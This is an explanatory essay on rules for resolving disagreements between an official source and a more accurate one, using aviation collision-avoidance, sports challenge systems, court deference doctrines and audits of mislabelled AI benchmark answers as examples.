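If the arbiter has to see the records, the manager can first test it on brackets that the laboratory has already cut open. The arbiter's answer should stay the same when only the sources' titles are swapped, and it should change when their records are swapped. A source described as no better than chance should lose its influence, and one described as highly accurate should gain influence. This last check matters because an arbiter that ignores every source would still pass the title swap and the chance-level check. Kumar and Chopra's intervention lowered the rate at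 which Qwen3.5 went along with wrong sources on trivia from 42.7% to 5.2%, but they didn't test whether the model could still learn from correct ones.

A written explanation isn't enough to show that the arbiter weighed the evidence. Batra and colleagues interrupted models that were about to change their answers in a debate and made them answer before writing any reasoning. In 48% to 65% of cases, the models already gave the answer they would later argue for. When models reconsidered alone instead of reading each other's messages, they did so in 13% to 35% of cases.

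Asking several copies of a model to debate until they agree doesn't solve the problem either. In the same study, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote taken before any discussion for two of the models, and the smaller gain for the third could have been chance. Debate also led all the copies to agree on a wrong answer more often than separate reconsideration did, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

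## Rules institutions use when an official and a better-performing source disagree

An arbiter needs time to hear both sides and has to start again with every new dispute, so institutions that expect many disputes usually decide in advance whose answer they will follow.

Sometimes there is no time to weigh the sources. Pilots on a collision course, for example, may have half a minute to act. People also need to predict what others will do, which is hard if everyone judges each case afresh. And if the source with the best record gets to decide, everyone has a reason to claim a good record. Suppose the second plant let any employee overrule the inspector after judging at least 19 of 20 brackets correctly. If 50 employees took the test and all were exactly as accurate as the inspector, at 82%, about five would pass by luck and could then overrule the inspector with no gain in accuracy.

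Institutions mostly use one of four designs. A *fixed priority* sets in advance which source to follow when the two conflict. A *limited challenge* lets the official's answer stand unless someone uses one of a limited number of challenges to have it checked. In *third-party review*, someone else examines the dispute and decides. A *transfer* gives the official's job to the better-performing source.

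### A fixed priority: the Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two planes. An air traffic controller in Zurich was directing both planes, which were at 36,000 feet. Both also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft. If a collision seems likely, TCAS gives a warning and then a *resolution advisory*, a spoken instruction to climb or descend. The units in the two planes coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

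The controller was working alone while his colleague rested, and he was busy with a delayed flight on another screen. The table follows the official *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
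| 36 | TCAS advises "climb" as the crew begin to descend | TCAS advises "descend", and the crew obey |
| 33 | Copilot points out the advisory, and the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | Controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew report their descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb, and the copilot points this out too | |

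The copilot who mentioned the advisories was sitting behind the other pilots and had no official function on the flight. According to the BFU, he was apparently the only one who understood how much the second advisory mattered.

The planes collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either source would have prevented the accident if both crews had followed it. Simulations showed that the first TCAS advisories would have separated the planes safely, and the BFU says the controller's instruction, though late, would also have worked if the Boeing hadn't followed its TCAS advisory to descend.

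Even when both sources are good, a fixed priority is useful because it keeps people from following different ones. Suppose a controller tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, while TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, advises the reverse. If each crew independently chooses TCAS 90% of the time, they will choose different sources in 18% of such conflicts (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and both planes will then move the same way. This would never happen if every crew always chose the same source.

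There were also reasons to prefer TCAS. The controller's screen refreshed only every 12 seconds, so it didn't clearly show the Boeing's descent until 8 seconds before the collision, and he didn't know about the advisories. TCAS is meant to give an advisory only when other ways of keeping planes apart have failed or are about to, so an advisory is evidence that the controller's plan has gone wrong, even if his record in ordinary conditions is good. The preference for TCAS applies only to these emergencies. TCAS can't detect a plane without a working transponder, so it would be a poor replacement for controllers in general.

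### What the guidance said before and after

The Tupolev crew had no clear rule to follow. Their operations manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. One of its tables listed the response to a TCAS advisory as a recommendation, but the manual also prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to an advisory. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which could mean either that TCAS mattered less or that it was the last resort when control had failed.

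The international guidance wasn't much better. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, told pilots that nothing in its procedures should stop them using their best judgment. It had warned against manoeuvring contrary to an advisory, but in a volume of mainly technical specifications.

The BFU listed the crew's manoeuvre and the controller's lateness as immediate causes, and the contradictory guidance as a systemic one. It also thought the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. They had already started to descend when the TCAS advisory came, and the controller's second instruction seemed to confirm that descending was right.

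Three months after the accident, BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow advisories whatever a controller says. *ACAS*, a guidance page for controllers, reports that the international procedures now contain this rule. (ACAS is the general name for systems like TCAS.) The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) made it law in the EU, and the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* sets the same priority. Both make an exception if following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. The Tupolev's manual already had a similar rule that warnings of an imminent collision with the ground took precedence over TCAS.

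Pilots often don't follow the rule even though it is written down. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* used radar data covering nine million flight hours and classified only 38% of advisories as followed. Pilots ignored or flew opposite to another 58%. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of controllers (IFATCA) and pilots, put the share flown in the opposite direction at 34%.

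These figures include responses that were too weak as well as deliberate refusals. FlightGlobal reported that about half of pilots told to climb or descend didn't reach the required rate. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation that did the study, said it couldn't directly determine whether this made flying less safe. But some pilots still obey the controller instead of the advisory. Learmount, an aviation journalist, describes a Boeing 767 pilot who ignored an advisory to descend and obeyed a controller's instruction to climb, while the pilot of an approaching Airbus followed an advisory to climb. The planes missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

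A fixed priority therefore depends on training, and it helps if the favoured source can adjust its advice when someone disobeys it. Before the Überlingen accident, engineers had developed a change to TCAS that would have made the Boeing's unit reverse its advice once the Tupolev kept descending. The planes would then have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had followed the new advice.

### A limited challenge: baseball's first season

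In 2026, Major League Baseball left ball and strike calls to umpires but let players challenge them, rather than requiring umpires always to follow the ball-tracking cameras. *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) explains that only the batter, catcher or pitcher may challenge a call, by tapping his cap or helmet immediately. The cameras then decide the call. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one each time it is wrong.

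The limit on failed challenges gives more influence to people who are usually right, without anyone having to measure their records first. If a team has probability *p* of being right on each challenge, it will win an average of 2*p*/(1 − *p*) challenges before its second failure, if the game lasts long enough. A team that is right 80% of the time will correct eight calls on average, compared with two for a team that is right half the time and half a call for one that is right 20% of the time. Bluffing uses up challenges that the team may need later.

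According to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, players made 10,557 challenges in the regular season, or 4.35 a game, and the system overturned 5,686 calls. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. The Los Angeles Times suggests catchers do better than pitchers because they watch the pitch from directly behind the plate, while pitchers are moving as they throw.

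Players challenge only a few calls, mostly ones that look wrong to them, so the 54% overturn rate does not show that umpires are wrong more often than right. If an umpire calls about 150 pitches a game, the overturned calls are about 1.6% of the total. The umpires' error rate, judged by the cameras, is higher than that because many of their mistakes go unchallenged.

The overturn rate can even rank two umpires the wrong way round. In this hypothetical example, both call 150 pitches:

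| | Wrong calls | Accuracy | Challenges | Overturned | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First umpire | 6 | 96% | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Second umpire | 12 | 92% | 6 | 3 | 50% |

The first umpire made half as many mistakes but had the higher overturn rate, because the teams challenged him only when they were fairly sure he was wrong.

Tactics visibly affected the real rate. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trọng tài robot” đảo ngược 54% quyết định bị khiếu nại*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the season, says players won 61% of challenges in the first three innings but only 40% in the ninth, usually the last. Umpires seem unlikely to improve that much by the end of a game. Early on, a team has a reason to save its challenges. In the ninth, an unused challenge is about to become worthless, so it makes sense to try doubtful ones. The stakes matter too. Atlanta's manager, Walt Weiss, told AP in *Hitters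 are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason*, "the lower the leverage, the more certainty you need to have".

AP also reported that the overturn rate rose to 59% in the first two rounds of the playoffs, but with only 121 challenges, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Individual umpires faced even fewer challenges. The four with perfect records had faced only two each.

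Teams have begun to keep records of their own players' challenges. The Dodgers' manager, Dave Roberts, barred the outfielder Andy Pages from challenging calls after he lost a challenge in a playoff game. Pages had won 11 of his 25 challenges in the regular season, or 44%, which is close to the 49% for all batters. Twenty-five challenges are too few to tell whether he is worse than average. Roberts may have had other reasons, such as Pages choosing unimportant moments, but the record alone doesn't support singling him out.

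To measure umpires' accuracy, the league has to compare their calls with the camera data on every pitch, including unchallenged ones, as it does when it grades umpires.

### How review changed tennis umpires' mistakes

A challenge system can also change how the official makes decisions. In 2006, top tennis tournaments began letting players challenge line calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. Hawk-Eye had already tracked balls in earlier matches, so *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) could compare umpires' calls before and after the change, including those no player challenged.

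Umpires made fewer mistakes overall once players could challenge their calls, but they also became more willing to call a ball in, so their mistakes shifted from calling good balls out to calling bad balls in. A likely reason is that a mistaken "out" stops a rally that should have continued, which makes being overruled especially embarrassing. Using a model of how umpires divide their attention, researchers estimated that umpires cared 37% more about avoiding this mistake than before. That figure depends on the model, but the shift in mistakes was observed directly in the calls.

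Something similar could be dangerous at the second plant. If production staff may challenge the inspector's rejections but nobody challenges his passes, he can avoid embarrassment by passing doubtful brackets. He might make fewer mistakes overall but let more cracked brackets leave the plant. The plant should let people challenge both rejections and passes.

### Third-party review: error rates in court

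Baseball and tennis can settle a challenge in seconds because both sides accept the cameras. When no such check exists, institutions often ask a third party to decide. Courts regularly fill this role, and American courts have changed their rules about how much weight to give the word of experts and officials.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that a morning sickness drug had caused their children's birth defects. The US Supreme Court held that before a jury hears scientific evidence, the judge must check that the method behind it is reliable. Many courts had previously asked only whether the relevant scientists generally accepted the method. The Court kept general acceptance as one factor and added whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what standards control its use, and its "known or potential rate of error".

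The last of these concerns a track record, usually the method's rather than the witness's. An examiner who matches bullets to guns may be better or worse than the examiners in the published tests.

The error rate also depends on how people count inconclusive answers. In one test, firearms examiners judged whether cartridge cases came from the same gun. In 2,178 comparisons of cases from different guns, they wrongly declared a match in 22, correctly ruled one out in 1,421 and called 735 inconclusive. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (2016) left out the inconclusive answers and reported an error rate of 1 in 66. Counting them as acceptable answers gives 1 in 99. A judge who asks only for the error rate could be given either figure. If a better examiner would have ruled out a match in most of the inconclusive cases, both figures make the examiners look more accurate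 than they were.

Judges may not be well equipped to tell which source has the better track record. Gatowski and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the Gatekeepers*, surveyed 400 American state judges and found that only 4% clearly understood what an error rate was. The survey is old, and judges have had more training since, but it shows a general weakness of third-party review. A neutral reviewer may know less than either side, like Goldman's novice choosing between two experts.

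### From deference to persuasion

American courts have to decide how much weight to give a government agency's reading of an unclear law. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), firefighters at a meat-packing plant wanted pay for nights spent waiting for alarms. The Supreme Court said the responsible agency's opinion could guide judges without binding them. Its weight depended on how thoroughly the agency had considered the question, how good its reasoning was, whether it had been consistent, and anything else that gave it "power to persuade."

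*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) gave agencies much more power. If a law was silent or ambiguous on the precise question, courts had to accept the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable, even if the judges thought another reading was better. *Chevron* resembles pre-emption because the agency's answer replaced the judge's own, whereas under *Skidmore* a judge treats that answer as evidence.

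The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that federal law requires judges to use independent judgment about what a statute means. Under *Skidmore*, they may still give an agency's view respect, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept to it. Congress can also explicitly give an agency discretion, and courts still defer to agencies on many questions of fact.

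The change probably matters in practice. In *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, Barnett and Walker (2017) examined more than 1,500 agency interpretations of statutes reviewed by federal appeals courts. Agencies won about 77% of the time when the court applied *Chevron*, 56% when it applied *Skidmore*, and less than 40% when it gave no deference. But the courts chose which test to apply, so the three groups contain different kinds of case, and the differences in win rates may exaggerate the effect of deference.

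There is a good case for keeping deference to agencies. In her dissent in *Loper Bright*, Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that some ambiguities take technical knowledge to resolve, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein". An agency that has regulated medicines for decades is more likely than a judge to give a sensible answer. Agencies also answer to an elected president, while federal judges serve for life. One agency can give one answer for the whole country, where a dozen appeals courts might give several.

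Roberts replied that judges are good at interpreting laws and can consider the agency's expert view without having to accept it. That works for the protein example if the agency explains itself well and the judge can understand the explanation. If the judge can't, *Skidmore* favors whoever writes more persuasively, which may be the company's lawyers.

Accuracy is a weaker reason to defer to an agency when the agency has changed its position. In *Chevron*, the Environmental Protection Agency had recently reversed its definition of a source of air pollution under a new president, and the Court deferred to the new definition. If the law had one right answer, the agency was wrong either before or after the reversal. Consistency is a reasonable sign of reliability when there is one right answer, and courts applying *Skidmore* consider it. If Congress had instead let the agency choose between acceptable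 policies, the reversal was not evidence of error. Judges can't settle the dispute over deference by checking an agency's past answers, because nobody has an independent way to tell which readings of ambiguous laws were right. The dispute is therefore at least as much about who should have the power to choose as about who is more likely to be right.

### Transferring the appointment

If one source is clearly better and can answer every question in time, an institution may make it the official source. Professional tennis has largely done this with electronic line calling. In 2025 the men's tour adopted it at all its events, and Wimbledon replaced its line judges after 147 years. The cameras now make the calls live, so players no longer need to challenge a human judge.

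In its first year as Wimbledon's authority on line calls, the electronic system failed during a fourth-round match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal. Operators had accidentally switched off tracking on part of the court for one game, and the system missed three balls that landed there. The umpire, who didn't know about the fault, called two of them himself. On the third, Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning the game when Kartal hit a shot well out. There was no call, so the umpire stopped play and ordered the players to replay the point. Kartal won the game, though Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

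Wimbledon's rule was that if the system failed to make a call, the umpire would make it, and the players would replay the point only if he couldn't tell. Pavlyuchenkova said the umpire told her afterwards he had seen the ball out. If so, he had the authority to give her the point but didn't use it. An official who has stopped making routine calls may hesitate to make a decisive one, especially if they don't know the machine has failed. The organisers later stopped operators from switching off the tracking by hand.

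There was a similar silent failure at Überlingen. The visual alarm that should have warned the Zurich controller about converging planes was off during maintenance, but his screen didn't show this and his colleagues didn't tell him. BFU estimated that the alarm would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. It recommended that such systems show controllers when they aren't working. People rely on a good source partly by assuming that nothing is wrong when it is silent, so a source that can fail silently is much more dangerous than one that visibly stops.

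Transferring authority to the better-performing source also makes it harder to tell whether that source is right. At the 2025 Madrid Open, Alexander Zverev thought a ball mark on the clay showed that the electronic line call was wrong. He photographed it with his phone and received a warning for unsportsmanlike conduct. He may have misread the mark, since a ball can skid or disturb loose clay. The tour can reasonably refuse to reopen points over photographs during a match. But ignoring marks when it tests the system afterwards would be a mistake, because without line judges it has few other independent checks.

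### How to choose a design

| Design | Speed | Mistakes that remain | Cost | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | Immediate | Those of the preferred source | Mainly training | Low, but people may ignore the rule |
| Limited challenge | As fast as the check | Those nobody challenges | One check per challenge | Tactical challenges, which the limit discourages |
| Third-party review | Often months or years | Those of the reviewer | High for each dispute | Parties with money can outlast or out-argue others |
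| Transfer | Immediate | Those of the new source, including failures | High at first, then low | Whoever controls the system can influence every answer |

The choice of rule depends first on how long the decision can wait. If it can't wait, only a fixed priority or a transfer will work. A fixed priority suits cases where the official is better most of the time but another source is better in recognisable emergencies. It is also the safest choice when several people must act on the same source, even if neither source is clearly more accurate.

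If the decision can wait and a trusted check is easy, a limited challenge usually works well because it directs checks to the calls people doubt most. It needs someone who can spot the mistake and has a reason to report it. In baseball, both teams watch every pitch, and each bad call hurts one of them. At the second plant, a cracked bracket would hurt future passengers, who aren't there to report it.

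The plant could therefore give the checker and everyone else on the line two challenges each per week against either kind of verdict. The laboratory would test the disputed brackets, and employees would keep a challenge if the test proved them right. The plant should also send the laboratory a random sample of unchallenged brackets, because the overturn rate alone doesn't show how accurate the inspector is.

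Third-party review makes more sense when there is no accepted test, such as when two customers read the specification differently. It is worth the effort if the answer will settle many later cases. The reviewer should see each source's reasons and any measured error rates, along with how many hard cases each source declined to answer.

The plant should consider transferring the job to the checker only when it has enough evidence that she is more accurate than the inspector. If she really is right 91% of the time and the inspector 82%, and their errors are independent, both would have to judge about 220 randomly chosen brackets to give the plant an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the checker then gets the job, someone else has to keep checking a sample of her verdicts. The plant also needs to decide in advance who will judge the brackets when she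 is ill, and give that person regular practice.

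## Resolving disputed labels from AI graders

AI developers need something like the second plant's challenge system, because their graders make mistakes too. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions for comparing models, with an answer key or test programs that determine which answers count as correct. When a strong model or a second judge gives a different answer, either the label or the challenger may be wrong, and counting their disagreements doesn't show which.

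### How to handle a dispute

It helps to start with the kind of fault someone is alleging, because that determines what a reviewer needs to see.

| Kind of dispute | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | The key says 41 and the right answer is 42 | Correct the key |
| Broken test | A program works, but the test rejects it for using a different function name | Repair the test |
| Ambiguous question | "Which bank is larger?" without saying how to measure size | Reword it, accept both answers or drop it |
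| Unclear criterion | Nobody has said whether a proof may cite a theorem without proving it | State the rule and regrade every answer it affects |
| No fault in the label | The challenger made a mistake | Keep the label |

The team that maintains the benchmark can then work through these steps:

1. Collect all the disputed labels and mix in a random sample of undisputed ones.
2. Give them to at least two reviewers, without showing which answer is official, who gave the other one or which items anyone disputed.
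3. Ask each reviewer to answer independently, with "both acceptable", "neither acceptable" and "can't tell" as options. A third reviewer settles any differences.
4. Record the verdict, the kind of fault and the reason beside the original label, without overwriting it.
5. Correct the key and give it a new version number.
6. Rescore every system on the new version, including those that never disputed a label.
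7. Use the random sample to estimate how many undisputed labels are wrong.

Reviewers should not know which source gave each label, because titles such as "official answer" influence both people and language models. Someone reviewing a test program has to see the test, but can first decide whether the disputed solution does what the written task asks.

The recorded reasons let other people challenge a correction. They can also show that several disputes have the same cause. If ten disputes come from one rounding rule, the team should check every question that uses the rule, including those nobody disputed.

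*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) does part of this routinely. The benchmark has 203 life-science research tasks, and on 181 of them a language model checks the automatic grading. The team settles any disagreements before assigning final scores. This can catch a mistake that only one of the two graders makes, but not one that both make.

### A worked example with 1,000 labels

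Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions with two options each, and 50 of its labels are wrong. A model is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the labelling errors. It will get 95 of the 950 correctly labelled questions wrong and 45 of the 50 mislabelled ones right. It therefore disputes 140 labels, of which 45, or 32%, are wrong.

A model that is right 98% of the time differs from the key on only 68 labels, and the key is wrong on 49 of them, or 72%. The log-odds rule gives the same percentages, because the odds of being right are 19 to 1 for the key, 9 to 1 for the first model, and 49 to 1 for the second.

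If reviewers then correct every wrong label among the disputes and make no mistakes themselves, the scores change as follows:

| | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the original key | 86.0% | 93.2% |
| Score after correcting disputed labels | 90.5% | 98.1% |
| Wrong labels left in the key | 5 | 1 |

The first model now scores half a point too high because, on five questions, it gave the same wrong answer as the one in the answer key. Nobody disputed those labels, so the model still gets credit for those answers.

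The errors left in the key also favour the model whose disputes prompted the review. An equally accurate rival whose errors were independent of both the key and the first model would score 89.6% on the corrected key, because it would answer most of the five still-mislabelled questions correctly and be marked wrong. The two models would score almost a point apart despite equal ability, because only the first model's disputes were used to choose which labels to check.

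The bias grows if the model and the key share more errors, perhaps because the same wording misled both the model and whoever wrote the key. If the model makes the same mistake as the key on 20 of the 50 wrong labels, it disputes 110 labels, and the key is wrong on 30 of them. The model's corrected score is 92.0%, although it is still right only 90% of the time.

A random sample of 100 of the 890 undisputed labels has about a 91% chance of including at least one of those 20, all of which a review of the disputes would miss. If the sample includes two, the team can estimate that about 18 undisputed labels are wrong. The model gave the wrong answer on all of them, so its estimated accuracy falls from 92.0% to 90.2%. The estimate is rough, since the sample could easily have included one or four. If the team checks 300 undisputed labels and finds no errors, it can be fairly confident that less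 than 1% are wrong.

Reviewers also make mistakes. In the original example, a reviewer who was right about 95% of the first model's 140 disputes would correct about 43 of the 45 wrong labels but would also make about five correct labels wrong. Including the five shared errors, the key would still have about 12 wrong labels. This is a good reason to require a second opinion before changing a label.

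### OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code to fix it, and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. OpenAI published the set in 2024, selecting the problems from 1,699 in an earlier benchmark after three engineers had reviewed each one.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check of 138 problems that o3, one of OpenAI's models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

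In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description didn't name, so many valid solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't specify. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three. Another 5.1% of the problems had other flaws.

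The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that were unusually likely to have faulty tests. At least 16.4% of the benchmark is faulty, which would be the share if the other 362 problems were all sound. Selecting problems a model often failed was also a poor way to find overly lenient tests, since models tend to pass those.

Some disputes can disappear because a model has already seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. A model that has learned the answer key will match it even where the key is unfair, which hides the fault.

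OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined each flagged task, ran its tests and summarised their findings for a researcher, who judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before reading the automatic analysis, and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

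Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so the estimate leaves out any faults among the other 445. But reviewers who know a filter flagged every task they see may be too ready to find faults. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have helped measure both problems.

The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. Engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. Repairing such tests would lower some scores.

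Models can also pass broken tasks. The best models' pass rate had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks. If that count is right, a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones, whether through lenient tests, good guesses or memory. Developers therefore can't correct a score by assuming that the model failed every broken task.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in both results because it sells models that are scored on these benchmarks. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and faulty tests are a more flattering explanation for that slowdown than weak models. But OpenAI also reported that its own model had memorised material from the benchmark, and it criticised one benchmark it had helped create and another it had recommended. The published examples are convincing, though the overall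 percentages would be more convincing if an organisation without competing models had repeated the reviews.

### Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Mathematicians reviewed each problem before it entered the set. Epoch AI had a random subsample reviewed again and found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

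In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, far more than had been found before. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, but said it would complete a thorough human review before publishing new scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the resulting version addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

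According to Epoch AI's list of changes, it corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the three easier tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in the hardest tier. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, including 19 of the 50 in the hardest tier.

The earlier estimate of 1 in 20 came from a random sample, which is the right way to choose what to check, but it includes only the errors that reviewers detected. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, so a reviewer who reads the solution without solving the problem could easily miss a mistake. The 42% figure may also include smaller corrections that the earlier estimate didn't count. That can't explain the whole gap, since about a third of the set was flagged for fatal errors.

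Epoch AI and OpenAI also had a stake in the correction. Epoch AI was checking its own benchmark, and it acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owns the problems. OpenAI's models may benefit from corrections that turn wrong answers into right ones. But admitting so many errors could hurt Epoch AI's reputation, which makes the high figure easier to believe.

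backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news aggregator's summary, says that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar. It also says that Epoch AI began by rescoring a selection of models. Until the rest have new scores, comparing an old score with a new one will make the newly scored model look better than it should.

### When two judges disagree

The same pattern of disagreement can mean different things on different benchmarks. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares JEV, a cheap judge that returns probabilities without explanation, with the much more expensive GPT-6 Astra on 990 items from three benchmarks. In RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two responses. In JudgeBench, it does the same for difficult questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding. In HaluEval, it decides whether the evidence supports an answer.

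At least one judge disagreed with the benchmark's label on 163 items. Li and colleagues added 20 items on which both judges agreed with the label. A member of the research team then reviewed all 183 without seeing the labels, the judges' answers or which items were in dispute. The team had planned to use a second human reviewer but used another language model instead. An author decided the 39 items on which the model and the first reviewer gave different answers.

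| Benchmark | Only one judge matched the label: final human decision | Neither judge matched the label: final human decision |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | JEV 5, GPT-6 17, undecided 7 | label 4, judges 5, undecided 5 |
| JudgeBench | JEV 1, GPT-6 57, undecided 11 | label 4, judges 1, undecided 10 |
| HaluEval | JEV 2, GPT-6 8, undecided 0 | label 1, judges 24, undecided 1 |

The last column shows why a team shouldn't automatically change a label when two strong judges reject it. That rule would have been right in 24 of 26 cases on HaluEval, but clearly right in only 1 of 15 on JudgeBench. Most of the JudgeBench cases were undecided, and in six of them both answers were acceptable, so the fault was in the question.

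Correcting the labels also reversed the ranking of JEV and GPT-6. On the 240 HaluEval answers in the review, JEV had scored 87.5% and GPT-6 86.7%. After the human decisions replaced 28 labels, JEV scored 95.8% and GPT-6 98.3%.

The RewardBench results are the least reliable. The human reviewer and the language model agreed on only 58% of the 50 items, and an author who had already seen some overall results decided the other 21. The first human reviewer also knew the purpose of the study. Favouritism towards JEV seems unlikely, though, because the human decisions favoured GPT-6 more than the original labels had.

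The 20 undisputed items are a weak check for shared errors. The human decision confirmed 18 of the labels, left two undecided and reversed none. But if one in ten undisputed labels were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain none of the wrong ones about 12% of the time.

### Why a stronger model's vote is not ground truth

Adopting a stronger model's answer in every dispute, though much cheaper than human review, would turn the key in the 1,000-question example into a copy of the model's answers, and the model would then score 100%. With the model that is right 90% of the time, wrong labels would double from 50 to 100.

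Deferring to the model that is right 98% of the time would reduce the number of wrong labels from 50 to 20, but all the remaining errors would be the model's own. Nobody could use the answer key to find that model's mistakes, and any other model that made the same mistakes would get credit for them.

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and Kohli's nine judges often made the same ones. The Dawid-Skene algorithm has the same problem because it estimates each judge's accuracy from its agreement with the others.

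A judge that reads the answer key can also adopt its errors. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark answers to physics questions, sometimes with a correct reference solution and sometimes with a false one. Correct solutions brought the models' marks closer to the human marks, and false solutions moved them further away, although the models still ranked the answers in much the same order. A second judge that has seen the key is therefore a poor check on whether the key is right.

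A stronger model may also be no better at settling the dispute. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 Olympiad proofs that human experts had already graded. When a proof counted as passing only if all three models passed it, the combined verdict differed from the human one on 121 proofs. Grayzel then had GPT-5.5, a stronger model than any of the three, regrade 40 of these without seeing the earlier grades. It agreed with the combined verdict on 18 and with the human verdict on 22.

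The sample included a larger share of the proofs that only the judges had passed than of those that only the human had passed. Adjusting for this raises the judges' share from 45% to about 48%. Because the sample is so small, the share for all 121 cases could plausibly be anywhere from a third to a little over 60%, so the vote gives almost no reason to prefer either side.

GPT-5.5's explanations suggest why. It usually followed the proof's general argument, then based its grade on one technical decision, such as whether the proof could cite a well-known theorem without proving it. A grader that is better at mathematics doesn't necessarily know what the competition allows, but a weaker model might be able to apply the rule if the organisers stated it.

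The grading scale caused many of the other disputes. Human graders could give any whole number from 0 to 7, and a proof needed at least 6 to pass. The model judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. Of the 45 proofs that the judges passed and the human failed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. A judge that agreed a proof deserved 5 had to give it either 1 or 6, and a 6 meant the proof passed.

GPT-5.5 used the same scale and instructions, so it had the same problem. When it sided with the human on these proofs, it gave 0 or 1, and its grades differed from the human's by an average of 2.9 points. Counting those cases as agreement hides that gap. Having the models regrade the proofs with partial credit allowed would be better than looking for a stronger arbiter.

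### AI grades and official exam marks

Partial credit also accounts for much of the difference between AI graders and human examiners. Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, had GPT-5.5 grade 520 handwritten submissions from two stages of India's Physics Olympiad selection and a university course in quantum mechanics. One examiner had given the official mark for each question, a second had checked it, and students could query the result. GPT-5.5 used the same marking rules but couldn't see the official marks.

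GPT-5.5 gave exactly the official mark on 63% of 7,058 question parts. The researchers studied the disagreements, revised the instructions and ran the grading again, which raised exact matches to 70%. Differences of more than one point fell from 13% of the parts to 7%. Some of this improvement may not carry over to other exams, because the researchers developed and tested the new instructions on the same papers.

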